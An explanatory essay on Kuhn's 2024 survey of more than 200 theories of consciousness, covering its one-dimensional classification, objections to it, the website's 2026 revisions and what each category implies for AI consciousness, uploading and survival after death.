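# Robert Lawrence Kuhn's "A Landscape of Consciousness": how the 2024 survey classifies theories of consciousness

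## How the survey came to be written, and the rules it follows

*A landscape of consciousness* (2024) is a survey of theories of consciousness by Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who trained as a neurophysiologist and hosts the American public television series *Closer To Truth*. Kuhn describes more than 200 theories and sorts them into ten categories, which run roughly from the most physical to the least. He then asks what each category would imply for four large questions, including whether machines could be conscious and whether anyone survives death. The paper is about 175,000 words long and takes up 142 double-column pages of the journal *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology*.

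### What a theory of consciousness has to explain

The word "consciousness" has several meanings. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A person is access-conscious of something when the information is available for reporting, reasoning and guiding action. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be in a state, such as how red looks or how a pain feels. Philosophers call these qualities qualia, and Kuhn's examples include the smell of garlic cooking in olive oil. Merely reacting to the world does not seem to require consciousness. *Consciousness science* (2025), a review article in the journal *Frontiers in Science*, gives the example of a phone camera, which is sensitive to its surroundings although there is little reason to think it has experiences.

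The artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky told Kuhn that consciousness is a "suitcase term", one name for dozens of separate processes, and that scientists searching for its location in the brain are wasting their time. Kuhn deals with this by limiting his survey to phenomenal consciousness, because he thinks almost everyone agrees that the real difficulty lies there.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave that difficulty its usual name, the hard problem, in a 1994 talk in Tucson. The problem is to explain why brain processing comes with experience at all. The "easy" problems, such as how the brain picks out a stimulus or produces a verbal report, are easy only in the sense that describing the mechanism would solve them. Chalmers told Kuhn that he had thought he was stating the obvious, and that Leibniz, Thomas Huxley and others had seen the problem long before him.

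Chalmers also supplied the best-known argument against materialism, the view that consciousness is wholly physical. In the version that Kuhn sets out it has four steps:

1. There are conscious experiences in our world.
2. A world physically identical to ours, but lacking those experiences, is logically possible.
3. So the facts about consciousness are something over and above the physical facts.
4. So materialism is false.

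The inhabitants of the world in step 2 are the "zombies" that give the argument its name. They talk and behave exactly as we do, but there is nothing it is like to be them. Nearly all the disagreement is about this step. Its defenders say that we can conceive of such a world, and its critics answer that people can conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. Frank Jackson, whom Kuhn quotes, gives the physicalist reply that a zombie twin seems possible at first, but on a closer look any physical duplicate of a person must feel pain on stubbing a toe. Daniel Stoljar argues instead that we may be ignorant of a kind of physical fact that bears on consciousness, in which case our sense of what is conceivable is a poor guide to what is possible.

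Kuhn remarks that one can object that a premise of the argument already assumes its conclusion, as arguably happens in the ontological argument for God's existence. A materialist holds that the physical facts settle whether there is experience, and step 2 denies this. The objection may not be fatal, since the premises of any valid argument contain its conclusion in some sense. The argument's force depends on whether someone who has not yet taken a side has an independent reason to accept step 2, and philosophers still disagree about that. Kuhn leaves the question open, but the answer matters a good deal for his survey, because if the argument works, every theory in his first and largest category is false.

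### Earlier classifications

Kuhn had several predecessors. In 2003 Chalmers divided views of consciousness into six types, A to F. As Kuhn summarises them, the first three stay within the physical world as science already describes it. On type A views, there is no relevant gap between knowing the physical facts and knowing the facts about experience. On type B views, there is a permanent gap in our knowledge, but it does not reflect a gap in reality. On type C views, the gap is expected to close eventually. Types D to F, on which consciousness is irreducible, are dualism, epiphenomenalism (on which consciousness has no effects of its own) and a form of monism on which mind and matter share one underlying nature. Kuhn matches each type to a part of his own survey, but the match is imperfect, since Chalmers counts epiphenomenalism among the irreducible views and Kuhn puts it under materialism.

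PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work of which Chalmers is a general editor, has six headings for theories of consciousness: representationalist, higher-order, functionalist, biological, panpsychist and miscellaneous. The miscellaneous heading includes monism, dualism and idealism, each of which has its own category in Kuhn's scheme.

In 2022, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Tim Bayne listed 22 theories of consciousness, essentially all neurobiological. They observed that theories seemed to be multiplying as data came in, when one would expect the data to rule some of them out. Kuhn calls this "telling" but does not say what it shows. *Consciousness science* offers part of an explanation, based on Yaron and colleagues' analysis of published experiments. Few theories are likely to be ruled out when only 15% of the experiments ended up challenging a theory and only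 7% tested more than one at once.

### How the paper was made

In a 2024 essay for the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), also titled *A Landscape of Consciousness*, Kuhn explains how he came to write the survey. The journal invited him to write broadly about consciousness. He was reluctant because he guessed how much work it would take, and he says he still "wildly underestimated" it. His first draft set philosophical and theological accounts beside the science, including Hindu, Buddhist, Daoist, Jewish, Christian, Islamic and Indigenous ones. In an earlier essay with the same title, from August 2024, he says he had given these the same kind of detail and seriousness as the materialist theories.

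The anonymous peer reviewer liked the scientific part but advised cutting the purely philosophical and theological theories because the journal's readers would not much care about them. Kuhn agreed that they probably would not. But he cared, and he was going to write a survey like this only once in his life, so he would take it elsewhere if the journal did not want all of it. The editors gave way and published it uncut. This is only Kuhn's account, and the reviewer may have had better reasons than it suggests. With the cuts, the survey would have been similar to Seth and Bayne's list, but much longer.

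The journal received the manuscript on 4 June 2023 and a revised version that September. It accepted the paper on 25 December and published it online on 26 January 2024. The print issue is dated August 2024.

Kuhn drew on decades of reading and on *Closer To Truth*, for which he has discussed consciousness with over 200 scientists and philosophers. He quotes these conversations alongside academic papers to convey the "feel and flavor" of each position as well as its arguments. Viewers also send him theories, and he admits to skimming most of them, though he says some have enriched the survey. He did not search the literature systematically, so the selection depends heavily on whom he met as a broadcaster over 25 years and what he found interesting. Kuhn acknowledges this, calling the result "idiosyncratic" more than once.

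### The rules

Kuhn's stated purpose is to "collect and categorize, not assess and adjudicate". He describes each theory as its adherents would, often in their own words, and includes criticism only where it is needed to make the description clear. In the FQxI essay, he says he tried to "inhabit" every theory as if he had thought of it himself. This approach is fair to the theorists but less helpful to readers, who learn what each theorist claims and much less often what anyone has found wrong with it.

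Kuhn also restricts the survey to what consciousness is, and discusses how it works, what it is for and how it evolved only where they help answer that question. He gives the example of a dispute among neuroscientists over whether consciousness depends on the front or the back of the brain. Supporters of global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its specialised systems, favour the front. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is a physical system's irreducible power to act on itself, favour the back. Kuhn says that if the two theories swapped places, it would probably make little difference to what either takes consciousness to be. The dispute therefore interests him only mildly, although it matters a great deal to anyone running the experiments.

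This restriction fits the philosophical theories better than the biological ones. Kuhn includes many materialist theories even though he wonders whether their proponents acknowledge the question of what consciousness is, since they set out to explain what happens in the brain or what causes what.

Kuhn asks that theories be rational and clearly argued, setting what he calls an "arbitrary hurdle of rationality or conceivability", but he doesn't require them to be scientifically testable. He tried to include all the well-known theories, and chose lesser-known ones for some originality, coherence "and, well, charm". These loose criteria largely explain why his total is so much higher than others. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a 2021 scoping review, found 29 theories in 68 articles. *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, a 2025 paper, puts the number of viable theories at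 about two dozen, where "viable" means well developed and with at least some proposed empirical support. The totals also depend on how finely theories are divided. The scoping review counts all quantum theories as one, while Kuhn lists them separately. A figure such as "over 200 theories" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rules for including and counting them.

Finally, the survey arranges eight of its ten categories on one line and puts the other two after its end. Kuhn says a realistic map would need at least three dimensions and many levels of nesting, and would probably be no closer to the truth. He settles for a "one-dimensional toy-model", which he calls arbitrary. The model has some hierarchy, since the materialist category has ten subcategories. The survey's entries are single theories, which sit inside those subcategories or directly inside the other categories.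 A theory's position on the line is not always a measure of how physical it is. Kuhn concedes that several of his later categories are arguably materialist, and says he separated them partly because each has become independent and prominent in recent times.

### The identity claim

Kuhn declines to judge the theories, but he makes one rather strong demand of them. He thinks any theory that offers a total explanation of consciousness, unless it makes consciousness fundamental, must at some point say that consciousness *is* some particular thing. Classic mind-brain identity theory, whose original version Kuhn does not accept, makes a claim of this form when it says that mental states are brain states, in the way that heat is the motion of molecules. Kuhn compares the identity he has in mind to that of the Morning Star and the Evening Star, which are both Venus, so nobody could remove one and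 keep the other.

Suppose a theorist says only that global broadcasting in the brain produces experience. That gives a cause of experience but no account of what experience is. Kuhn considers the theory incomplete until its author adds that the broadcasting and the experience are the same thing. He cites the philosopher David Papineau, who argues that all materialist theories are fundamentally identity theories, whichever brain process they involve. Philosophers disagree about whether adding this identity would solve the hard problem. Its defenders say that it needs no explanation, just as no one needs to explain why Venus is Venus. Their opponents think experience is different, because one can apparently understand both descriptions fully and still not see why they should fit the same thing.

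The exception also raises a difficulty. Kuhn calls consciousness fundamental if nothing at a deeper level can totally explain it. A strongly emergent property is one that the parts of a system could not explain even in principle, so strongly emergent consciousness ought to count as fundamental by that definition. Yet Kuhn introduces strong emergence as one of the options that remain if consciousness is *not* fundamental. If strongly emergent consciousness does count as fundamental, the identity claim comes close to being true by definition, because a theory either reduces consciousness completely or it doesn't. If it does not count as fundamental, strong emergence is a counterexample, because it neither identifies consciousness with anything physical nor takes it as basic. Kuhn does not choose between these readings in his short discussion.

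### Objections, and Kuhn's replies

Kuhn printed objections that some readers raised before publication. He had written that the ultimate explanation of consciousness, whatever it is, must be embedded somewhere in the landscape. Mariusz Stanowski, an artist and philosopher, answered that creative work produces coherent structures, whereas Kuhn had produced a collection, and that the solution lies outside it. Kuhn replied that he meant the right theory's basic elements would fit the survey's structure and the theory would bear a family resemblance to those now on the list. He said he did not mean that it was already there, "hidden in plain sight".

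This weaker claim is sensible, but it is not worth much as a prediction, because a scheme with places for physical, mental, dual and neutral foundations, plus a category for theories that challenge the whole enterprise, could fit almost any theory. It also doesn't answer Stanowski's complaint about synthesis, since the survey doesn't try to combine the theories. The philosopher William Hirstein, another early reader, thought that many of them were consistent and were "touching different parts of the same elephant".

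The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, two of whose ideas have entries in the survey, noted how broad the draft was and suggested that a "Sniff Test" might be relevant. Kuhn wrote that he favoured such a test but recognised that "olfactory bulbs do differ". His whole defence of the survey's breadth is that people disagree about which theories would fail, so he doesn't let any one person decide. He does not say whether any theory did fail.

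Treating the theories equally could suggest that they have equal merit. Kuhn anticipates this and asks readers not to mistake the theories' "visual equality" for equality of truth, or the length of an entry for its importance. He says the shortest can be the strongest, and obscure theories sometimes need more words. These warnings are clear, but they come at the start of a paper that most people will consult one entry at a time. Someone who looks up two theories, one with decades of experiments behind it and one with none, will find both in their advocates' best prose, with no rating of either. Apart from a brief personal hunch on the last page, Kuhn doesn't rate the theories in the survey, and he again declines to rank them in *RLK Reflections*, on the survey's later website.

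### How others have used it

The warmest review came from Àlex Gómez-Marín, a physicist and neuroscientist at the Instituto de Neurociencias in Alicante. In *Seeing the consciousness forest for the trees*, Gómez-Marín (2024) counts about 225 theories and says that Kuhn's descriptions of them "without the urge to adjudicate" deserve nothing but praise. He complains that researchers treat theories like toothbrushes, in that everyone has one and nobody wants to use anyone else's. He grants that most of the theories are neither mathematically formulated nor testable, but still thinks it is too early to start eliminating them. He was hardly a detached reviewer, since he drew the survey's Figure 3, which pictures the whole landscape, and Kuhn thanks him for comments and for suggesting more theories.

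Published criticism of the classification itself is hard to find. Scholars mostly cite the survey in passing, as evidence of how many theories there are, and they tend to be less pleased by the number than Kuhn is. *Consciousness science* cites it for "over 200 distinct approaches" in a passage about a field in "uneasy stasis", where researchers may talk past each other. Larissa Albantakis, who works on IIT, cites the survey in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) to illustrate the proliferation of "theories" (the quotation marks are in the original), and says that many proposals are too vague about mechanisms to judge whether they are coherent. Kuhn has a stock reply to complaints about the number of theories, only partly in jest: "It's not that we have too many; it's that we have one too few."

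*Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, a 2025 paper by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues that lists Kuhn among the reviews of the field, raises a deeper problem. The paper grew out of a public debate between proponents of leading theories, who found more controversy than agreement even on what consciousness is. It suggests that the theories may be explaining different things. If so, it is misleading to arrange them on one line as rival answers to one question, and moving an entry left or right would not fix that. Kuhn partly concedes this when he says that each theory sets its own agenda.

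*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine*, a 2025 paper, calls the taxonomy helpful but points to another gap. It observes that nearly every theory in the taxonomy has to distinguish conscious things from non-conscious ones and needs some empirical way to justify the distinction. Classifying theories by their metaphysics does not provide that justification.

Kuhn refused to judge the theories, but one reader set out to do so. Cameron Alldredge wrote *Breaking the Boundaries of the Brain* as a research submission to the Institute of Noetic Sciences, an organisation that studies psychic phenomena. Alldredge (2024) calls the survey "a fantastic resource" and proposes to do "exactly what [Kuhn] did not" by analysing, assessing and adjudicating. He starts from a conviction that he has personally witnessed telepathy and precognition. He groups theories on which consciousness reaches beyond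 the brain under eight headings and compares them on points such as testability, but he leaves out their materialist rivals. Kuhn can hardly be blamed for that omission, but it shows how easily an advocate can use the survey's sympathetic descriptions to promote one group of theories.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several Google DeepMind researchers, sort theories on the opposite principle in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They set aside the question Kuhn puts first, what consciousness is, and ask which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. They arrange the theories by the level of description each treats as decisive: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, or the organism together with its environment. They exclude only views that deny any discoverable link between experience and organisation. A dualist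 and a materialist who agree about which organisation matters can share a level in this scheme, though they are far apart on Kuhn's line.

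## From panpsychism to idealism, the two categories off the line, and the changes made by 2026

The first four categories on Kuhn's line are Materialism, Non-Reductive Physicalism, Quantum Theories and Integrated Information Theory. Most of the theories in them start from matter, either the brain or, for IIT, any physical system with the right causal structure. Non-reductive physicalists think that everything is physical but that mental states can't be reduced to physical ones. From the fifth category onwards, most theorists treat consciousness as a fundamental part of reality, but they differ over what else is fundamental.

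### Panpsychisms

Panpsychists hold that the basic ingredients of the physical world already have experience, or something from which experience can arise. Annaka Harris, a science writer with an entry in the survey, allows that all matter may have some primitive consciousness but denies that a rock has a point of view.

The philosopher of physics David Wallace explains the motive. Materialists have trouble explaining experience, and dualists have trouble explaining how it could cause anything, since physical causes seem to be enough to explain physical events. But physics describes only how particles and fields act on one another, not what they are in themselves. If they are conscious in themselves, then consciousness exists at the most basic level and is what does the causing, without adding a new force to the equations.

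In micropsychism, the traditional version of panpsychism, experience starts with very small things. This leads to the combination problem, which is how countless tiny subjects, each with rudimentary experience, could make up one person who sees a whole room. William James illustrated the problem in 1890 with twelve men who are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. However tightly the men are packed together, there will be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere.

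Some panpsychists, whom Chalmers calls constitutive, reply that small experiences somehow add up to ours. Others say that ours emerges from them as something new, which nobody could have derived from the parts. This second view avoids the addition but requires an unexplained leap, and panpsychists often reject materialism precisely because it requires one.

Cosmopsychists take the universe as a whole to be the one fundamental conscious thing, from which smaller minds derive. The philosopher Yujin Nagasawa has argued that starting from the cosmos avoids the combination problem, since small minds don't have to combine into larger ones. But cosmopsychists must then explain how the cosmic mind divides, and it is not obvious that this is easier. Nagasawa has also argued that we are cognitively unable to show either how small experiences aggregate or how a cosmic one breaks up into ours, so panpsychism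 might be true and we could never prove it.

Philip Goff, probably panpsychism's best-known advocate, argues that the purely quantitative language of physics cannot capture qualities. If it could, we could use mathematics to tell a colour-blind neuroscientist what seeing red is like. He answers the combination problem with a hybrid view in which the subjects of experience are strongly emergent but the qualities they experience are not. He also argues that the universe is an agent that responds to value, a claim his argument about colour does not depend on. He thinks such a universe would explain the apparent fine-tuning of physical laws for life more simply than God or a multiverse would.

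Kuhn breaks his own rule here by quoting panpsychism's critics, saying he would feel remiss otherwise. The philosopher John Searle objects that consciousness comes in separate units and can't be spread over the universe "like a thin veneer of jam". The physicist Sean Carroll argues that if consciousness changes how particles behave, it conflicts with very well tested physics, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see what it explains. Wallace's version avoids the conflict with physics, but it is still hard to see what consciousness explains.

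### Monisms

Materialists and idealists are both monists in the ordinary sense, since each thinks reality consists of one kind of thing. Kuhn's Monisms category is mostly for people who think this one thing is neither simply matter nor simply mind. He admits he put some theories there because every other category seemed less appropriate.

Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, rests on the gap that Wallace describes. We know from physics, for instance, that mass resists acceleration and attracts other mass. Russellian monists think that something with a nature of its own must underlie this structure, and that its nature helps to explain consciousness. Daniel Stoljar distinguishes four accounts, on which this nature is experience, a precursor of experience, something physical that physics doesn't describe, or something neutral between mental and physical. The first is a form of panpsychism,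 and the third is materialism with a broad definition of "physical". Russellian monism therefore covers a range of positions on Kuhn's line.

Dual-aspect monists say that mind and matter are two sides of one underlying reality. They deny that either side produces the other, which separates them from both materialists and idealists. The physicist and philosopher Harald Atmanspacher contrasts two versions of this view. In the Russellian version, neutral elements combine, and their arrangement determines what counts as mental or physical. In the version he favours, the underlying reality is an undivided whole that splits into mind and matter, neither of which reduces to the other or to the whole. He suggests that correlations between mind and matter might remain from that original unity. He bases this idea on an analogy with quantum physics, and concedes that it goes well beyond present quantum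 theory.

The trouble with the neutral and dual-aspect versions is that it's hard to say what the underlying reality is. If we call it neither mental nor physical, we have only said what it isn't, and we still need to explain why it has mental and physical aspects.

### Dualisms

Kuhn defines dualism as the view that a person has a nonphysical part as well as a physical brain. He thinks this is what the vast majority of people believe, mostly because they grew up with it, and that most professional philosophers in the West reject it. He gives four reasons for the rejection:

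- A physical world in which every event has a physical cause leaves no room for a soul to act.
- Two kinds of stuff are one more than we may need.
- Nobody knows how souls work.
- Academics who have stopped relying on God have lost an obvious supplier of souls.

The first of these, the problem of mental causation, is the most serious. If physical causes fully account for my arm going up, my decision to raise it plays no causal role. Critics often add that a mind pushing on a brain would violate the conservation of energy. One entry on the survey's website, which Closer To Truth runs, gives J. Brian Pitts's reply that this argument is circular. Energy is conserved where the laws have a certain symmetry, and a mind acting on a brain would break that symmetry at that place, so insisting on conservation there assumes that no mind is acting. Pitts's reply removes an argument against interaction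 but provides no evidence for it, and nobody has observed a neuron firing because of something nonphysical.

The category also includes property dualism, which doesn't fit Kuhn's definition. Property dualists believe that only physical substance exists, but that brains have mental properties that physical properties can't explain. Chalmers defends a version he calls naturalistic dualism, which involves no soul and nothing supernatural. Property dualists face the causal problem too, and the epiphenomenalists among them accept that pain plays no part in making people complain of it.

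Richard Swinburne, a Christian philosopher, defends the strongest version, substance dualism. He said on *Closer To Truth* that a complete account of the world must list its substances as well as their properties. His criticism of John Polkinghorne, a physicist and priest who thought of the soul as a pattern of information that God could remember and re-embody, shows why he holds this view. Swinburne points out that God could then make a few thousand beings with my pattern, and only one of them could be me. Something other than the pattern must therefore determine which one I am, and Swinburne takes this to be the soul. An opponent can ask what makes a particular soul mine, since I have no independent way to check which one I have.

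Emergent dualists think that minds come into existence naturally when matter reaches a certain kind of complexity. This removes the need for something to supply souls and fits the fact that minds seem to appear when brains do. But how minds emerge remains unexplained, as does how they then act on the brain.

About half of the 20 entries under dualism in Kuhn's 2024 outline concern souls in religious or esoteric traditions, including Jewish, Christian, Islamic, Indian and Indigenous accounts. They are not all dualist in the same sense. The Hebrew Bible uses two words, *nephesh*, often translated as "soul", and *ruach*, "spirit". Thomas Aquinas, as the philosopher Eleonore Stump reads him, thought of the soul as something like a configuration of material components, unlike Descartes's separate thinking substance. Religious belief also doesn't require dualism. Kuhn lists Peter van Inwagen, a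 Christian who believes in the resurrection of the dead and thinks human beings are wholly material, under Non-Reductive Physicalism.

### Idealisms

Idealists hold that consciousness is fundamental and that the physical world derives from it. They don't have to explain how matter produces experience, but they must explain why there is a stable world that everyone seems to share and nobody can wish away. Those who believe in a single cosmic mind must also explain why there appear to be many minds, a problem they share with cosmopsychists.

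Bernardo Kastrup's analytic idealism answers the last question with an analogy from psychiatry. People with dissociative identity disorder seem to have several centres of awareness in one mind, and Kastrup thinks each of us is a dissociated part of a universal mind in roughly this way. In his view, matter is how the mental activity outside us appears to us, and a brain is how someone's inner life appears from outside. The disorder is real, but every known patient has a brain, so these cases can't show whether a mind without one could dissociate.

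Donald Hoffman, a cognitive psychologist, begins with evolution. He and his colleagues ran simulations in which creatures that perceived only what mattered for survival outcompeted creatures that perceived the world accurately. He concludes that space, time and objects are like icons on a computer desktop, which are useful because they hide what is going on underneath. He thinks a network of conscious agents lies underneath. This last claim needs a separate argument, since a materialist could agree that perception misleads us and still think that whatever it hides is physical. It is also somewhat awkward to use evolution, a theory about organisms in space and time, to show that space and time are only an interface.

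Indian thinkers developed idealism much earlier, and their versions differ. Sri Ramana, a twentieth-century sage, distinguished awareness that knows objects from awareness that knows only itself, which classical Advaita Vedanta calls pure consciousness. Sri Aurobindo thought matter was real, as one of several levels in which a single divine consciousness expresses itself. In a *New Scientist* article, *What 350 different theories of consciousness reveal about reality* (2025), Kuhn writes that most Hindu traditions regard the physical world as a mere illusion. This is too sweeping, because it doesn't fit Aurobindo or the Samkhya school, which treats matter and consciousness as separate realities. The survey is more careful, and also lists Indian views under Panpsychisms and Dualisms.

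### The two categories off the line

Kuhn groups Anomalous and Altered States Theories by the evidence their authors cite, which includes telepathy and other "psi" phenomena, near-death experiences, meditation and psychedelics. Someone who accepts such evidence may be a dualist, an idealist or something else, so the category has no natural position between physical and nonphysical theories. Charles Tart, for example, used his work on altered states and parapsychology to support a form of dualism, while Carl Jung proposed a collective unconscious to which every individual mind connects.

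The evidence varies greatly in quality. After more than a century of research, parapsychologists have not produced a psi effect that independent laboratories can reliably reproduce, and most scientists do not accept that one exists. Some people who survive cardiac arrest sincerely report near-death experiences. Researchers have hidden images near hospital ceilings, where only someone floating above the bed could see them, but there has been no confirmed sighting. Kuhn observes that even a few true cases would refute every materialist theory. He says he is open-minded, but "I still skew skeptical".

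Psychedelics and meditation belong to ordinary science, since mainstream laboratories measure their effects on the brain. The further claim that they reveal a nonphysical reality lacks support. Even the grouping by evidence is not strict, since the survey places the theory of Robin Carhart-Harris, who studies psychedelics, under Materialism. It is there because it explains the richness of conscious states by the entropy, or disorder, of brain activity.

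Challenge Theories are off the line because their proponents doubt the available answers, the question, or our ability to deal with it. Thomas Nagel argues that we currently have no conception of what a physical explanation of experience would be like. Colin McGinn goes further and says that human intelligence will never uncover the bond between mind and brain. His position, mysterianism, allows that the bond could be perfectly natural yet beyond our understanding, as calculus is beyond a dog's. It is also hard to test, since our failure to solve the problem so far doesn't show that we can't.

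In his entry, Nagasawa asks what would follow if matter had no deepest level and every part had smaller parts. He argues that this would be a problem for materialists, dualists and idealists alike, because they all make claims about what exists at the deepest level. The survey's line would then have no basis for ordering their theories.

### Cases that test the line

Some double entries are harmless because they cover different ideas by the same author. Rupert Sheldrake, a biologist well outside the mainstream, appears under Panpsychisms for his idea that self-organising systems, perhaps including the sun, have minds. He also appears under Anomalous theories for his idea that "morphic fields" shape everything from ant colonies to flocks of birds.

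Galen Strawson argues that everything is physical, that experience undeniably exists, and that it could not arise from wholly non-experiential stuff, so physical stuff must involve experience. This is panpsychism, but Strawson calls it "real materialism", and he is also attracted to the view that the universe is a single thing. Kuhn puts the main entry on Strawson under Monisms and a short one under Panpsychisms, because Strawson so prominently enlarges the meaning of "physicalism". That seems to be a reason to put him under Materialism, at the other end of the line.

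Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that reality consists of events with some degree of experience, appears in two categories that are far apart. He is under Materialism because one interpreter calls his view a kind of physicalism, and under Panpsychisms because another connects it with recent panpsychists. Kuhn calls this an "odd decision". Donald Davidson has only one entry, under Monisms, although Kuhn describes his theory as a form of property dualism that shares features with non-reductive physicalism.

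The Buddhist entry is hard to classify. Kuhn lists the view that phenomenal consciousness is empty and illusory under Idealisms, but cites a similar Buddhist argument under illusionism, a materialist position. Illusionists such as Keith Frankish deny that experience has the intrinsic qualities it seems to have. The Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna, who has his own entry on the website, similarly held that experience occurs but has no intrinsic nature and no ultimate subject. He said the same about everything else, including brains, so he can't be a materialist in Frankish's sense. But the website's definition of idealism requires consciousness to be the foundation of reality, which it can't be if it is as empty as its objects. Closer To Truth acknowledges that Buddhism could have its own category. The Yogācāra school fits idealism much better, since some of its interpreters do treat consciousness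 as the sole basis of the phenomenal world.

Kuhn's 2025 account of the field suggests why such cases recur. He first divides theorists into dualists and monists, then puts materialism and idealism at opposite ends of a line. A branching diagram based on the first division would group the two together, since both are monisms. No single ordering can show both how physical a theory is and how many basic kinds of thing it allows. Kuhn claims "no privileged perspective" for his categories.

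### The website by August 2026

Closer To Truth launched the Landscape of Consciousness website in 2025 with over 350 theories, as Kuhn recalls in *Robert Lawrence Kuhn reflects on 2025*. By August 2026, Closer To Truth put the total at about 500, about 450 of them with their own pages. The *Landscape of Consciousness* index lists 462 pages, though these include overviews, histories and critiques as well as theories. Materialism has 201 of the pages. Idealisms has grown from 15 entries in the 2024 outline to 44 pages, and Challenge from 8 to 30, while Monisms grew only from 12 to 18.

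The website adds an eleventh category, Phenomenology, the disciplined study of experience from the first-person point of view, with entries for Edmund Husserl, Jean-Paul Sartre and others. Closer To Truth describes it as independent of any theory about the physical basis of consciousness. Like the two categories Kuhn had already left off the line from physical to nonphysical theories, it therefore has no obvious place there. Two older categories now have wider names, with Integrated Information Theory becoming Information and Quantum Theories becoming Quantum & Dimensions.

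Materialism now has 13 subcategories, up from ten. Eliminative/Illusionism and Mind-Brain Identity are now separate from the general philosophical theories. First-Order and Higher-Order theories have replaced the single Representational group. First-Order theories explain experience by representations of the world, while in Higher-Order theories experience also requires a representation of one's own mental state.

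Several theories have moved since 2024:

| Theorist | Place in 2024 | Place in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| David Bentley Hart | Monisms | Idealisms |
| Henri Bergson | Anomalous and Altered States | Dualisms |
| Christopher Langan | Anomalous and Altered States | Information |
| Michael Levin (his "mind everywhere" framework) | Materialism | Challenge |
| Francisco Varela | Materialism | Phenomenology |

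Hart's move is easy to understand, since he is a theologian who holds that being and consciousness are ultimately one in God. In 2024 Kuhn listed him as a monist but described his view, with some simplification, as "an idealist form of panpsychism". Bergson's move matters more for how the survey works, because he is now classified by his views on mind and matter instead of being grouped with the parapsychologists. Epiphenomenalism now has a page under Dualisms as well as one under Materialism, which brings Kuhn's classification closer to Chalmers's.

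### The interactive maps

The website also has four interactive maps, which partly make up for the limits of placing theories on a single line. Closer To Truth's *LOC Interactive Maps* describes one that plots each theory by the physical scale at which its author locates consciousness, from the quantum level through neurons and whole brains to the universe. The other axis runs from materialism to idealism, so a quantum theory and a neural network theory can be equally materialist but far apart on the map. Larger shapes represent theories with more Google Scholar hits, shapes with more edges represent more complex theories, and lines join related ones. Another map compares Google Scholar rankings with ordinary Google rankings to show where the interests of scholars and the public differ.

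According to *Landscape of Consciousness* (Önduygu, 2025), Deniz Cem Önduygu designed the maps, and two collaborators, Eser Aygün and Amaç Herdağdelen, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, to score each theory's features and its similarity to other theories. Önduygu says that the theorists authenticated the website's theories, which is possible only for living theorists, but doesn't say whether anyone checked the scores against human judgement. Closer To Truth warns that some of the scoring is "more arbitrary" and invites corrections.

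None of this breaks Kuhn's rule against judging which theories are true. But someone has to decide how complex a theory is or how close it is to idealism, and the theory's author might well disagree. Kuhn made these judgements himself in the 2024 paper and often explained them in the text. A number from a language model is harder to dispute because readers can't see the reasons for it.

The maps also end the "visual equality" that Kuhn worried about in 2024, since a theory with a large literature now looks bigger than one that hardly anybody has discussed. This is probably an improvement for newcomers, provided they remember that Google Scholar hits include papers by a theory's critics as well as its supporters.

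## What the survey infers about AI consciousness, mind uploading and survival

Kuhn collected the theories partly to show that questions such as whether AI could be conscious "cannot be understood except in the light of particular theories of consciousness". Anyone who answers such a question relies on some theory, even if they don't name it. This is the second of two central theses in his October 2024 essay, the first being that the search should stay broad.

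At the end of the survey, Kuhn applies his classification to four "big questions": whether life has any ultimate meaning, purpose or value; whether AI could be conscious; whether people could upload their first-person selves to a non-biological medium, which he calls virtual immortality; and whether they survive death in some other way. For the last three, he gives tentative conclusions in a few words per category.

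| Category | AI consciousness | Virtual immortality | Survival after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | Yes | Yes | No, with two possible exceptions |
| Non-Reductive Physicalism | Likely | Likely | Unlikely, except by resurrection |
| Quantum Theories | Yes (the "lead category") | Probably, with uncertainty | Maybe |
| Integrated Information Theory | Uncertain | No verdict | No verdict |
| Panpsychisms | Probably | Probably | Unlikely (a long shot) |
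| Monisms | Likely for some | Likely for some | Unlikely, except by resurrection |
| Dualisms | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes, as the same person |
| Idealisms | Likely | Likely | Yes, but with the self blurred or lost |
| Anomalous and Altered States | Possibly | Not needed | Yes |
| Challenge Theories | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

Kuhn discusses IIT under uploading and survival and treats both as open questions, but he leaves IIT out of the two summaries. He doesn't mention Challenge Theories in any of the three summaries, or explain why. The omission makes some sense for a mysterian like McGinn, because someone who thinks we can't understand how brains produce consciousness has little basis for saying which machines would have it. But the summaries could still have included "we can't know" as an answer.

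Kuhn says he would be "hard-pressed" to find any ultimate purpose under Materialism, though people can create their own purposes. Almost all dualist and idealist theories offer an ultimate purpose, and several categories fall in between. His inferences about purpose are his loosest, since people could have souls in a universe without purpose.

### The indicator report

Kuhn begins his discussion of AI with *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, by Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023). They derived 14 "indicator properties" from neuroscientific theories and looked for them in existing AI systems. One indicator, from global workspace theory, is a workspace of limited capacity that makes its contents available to many specialised modules. They avoided behavioural tests because developers can train a system to imitate people even if it works very differently from them. No system they examined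 was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they thought existing techniques could produce many of the indicators.

Kuhn reports Butlin and colleagues' conclusion as "no obvious barriers to building AI systems that could be conscious". This is close to wording they had withdrawn five months before the survey appeared. Their version of 21 August 2023 referred to "no obvious barriers to building conscious AI systems". A day later, they changed this to no obvious technical barriers to building systems that satisfy the indicators. They explained in a footnote that such a system would not definitely be conscious.

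The main assumption in Butlin and colleagues' report, as Kuhn stresses, is computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They adopted it as a working hypothesis for practical reasons and left out IIT as incompatible with it. Their report therefore describes what to look for if computational functionalism is correct, but it can't help anyone choose between Kuhn's categories.

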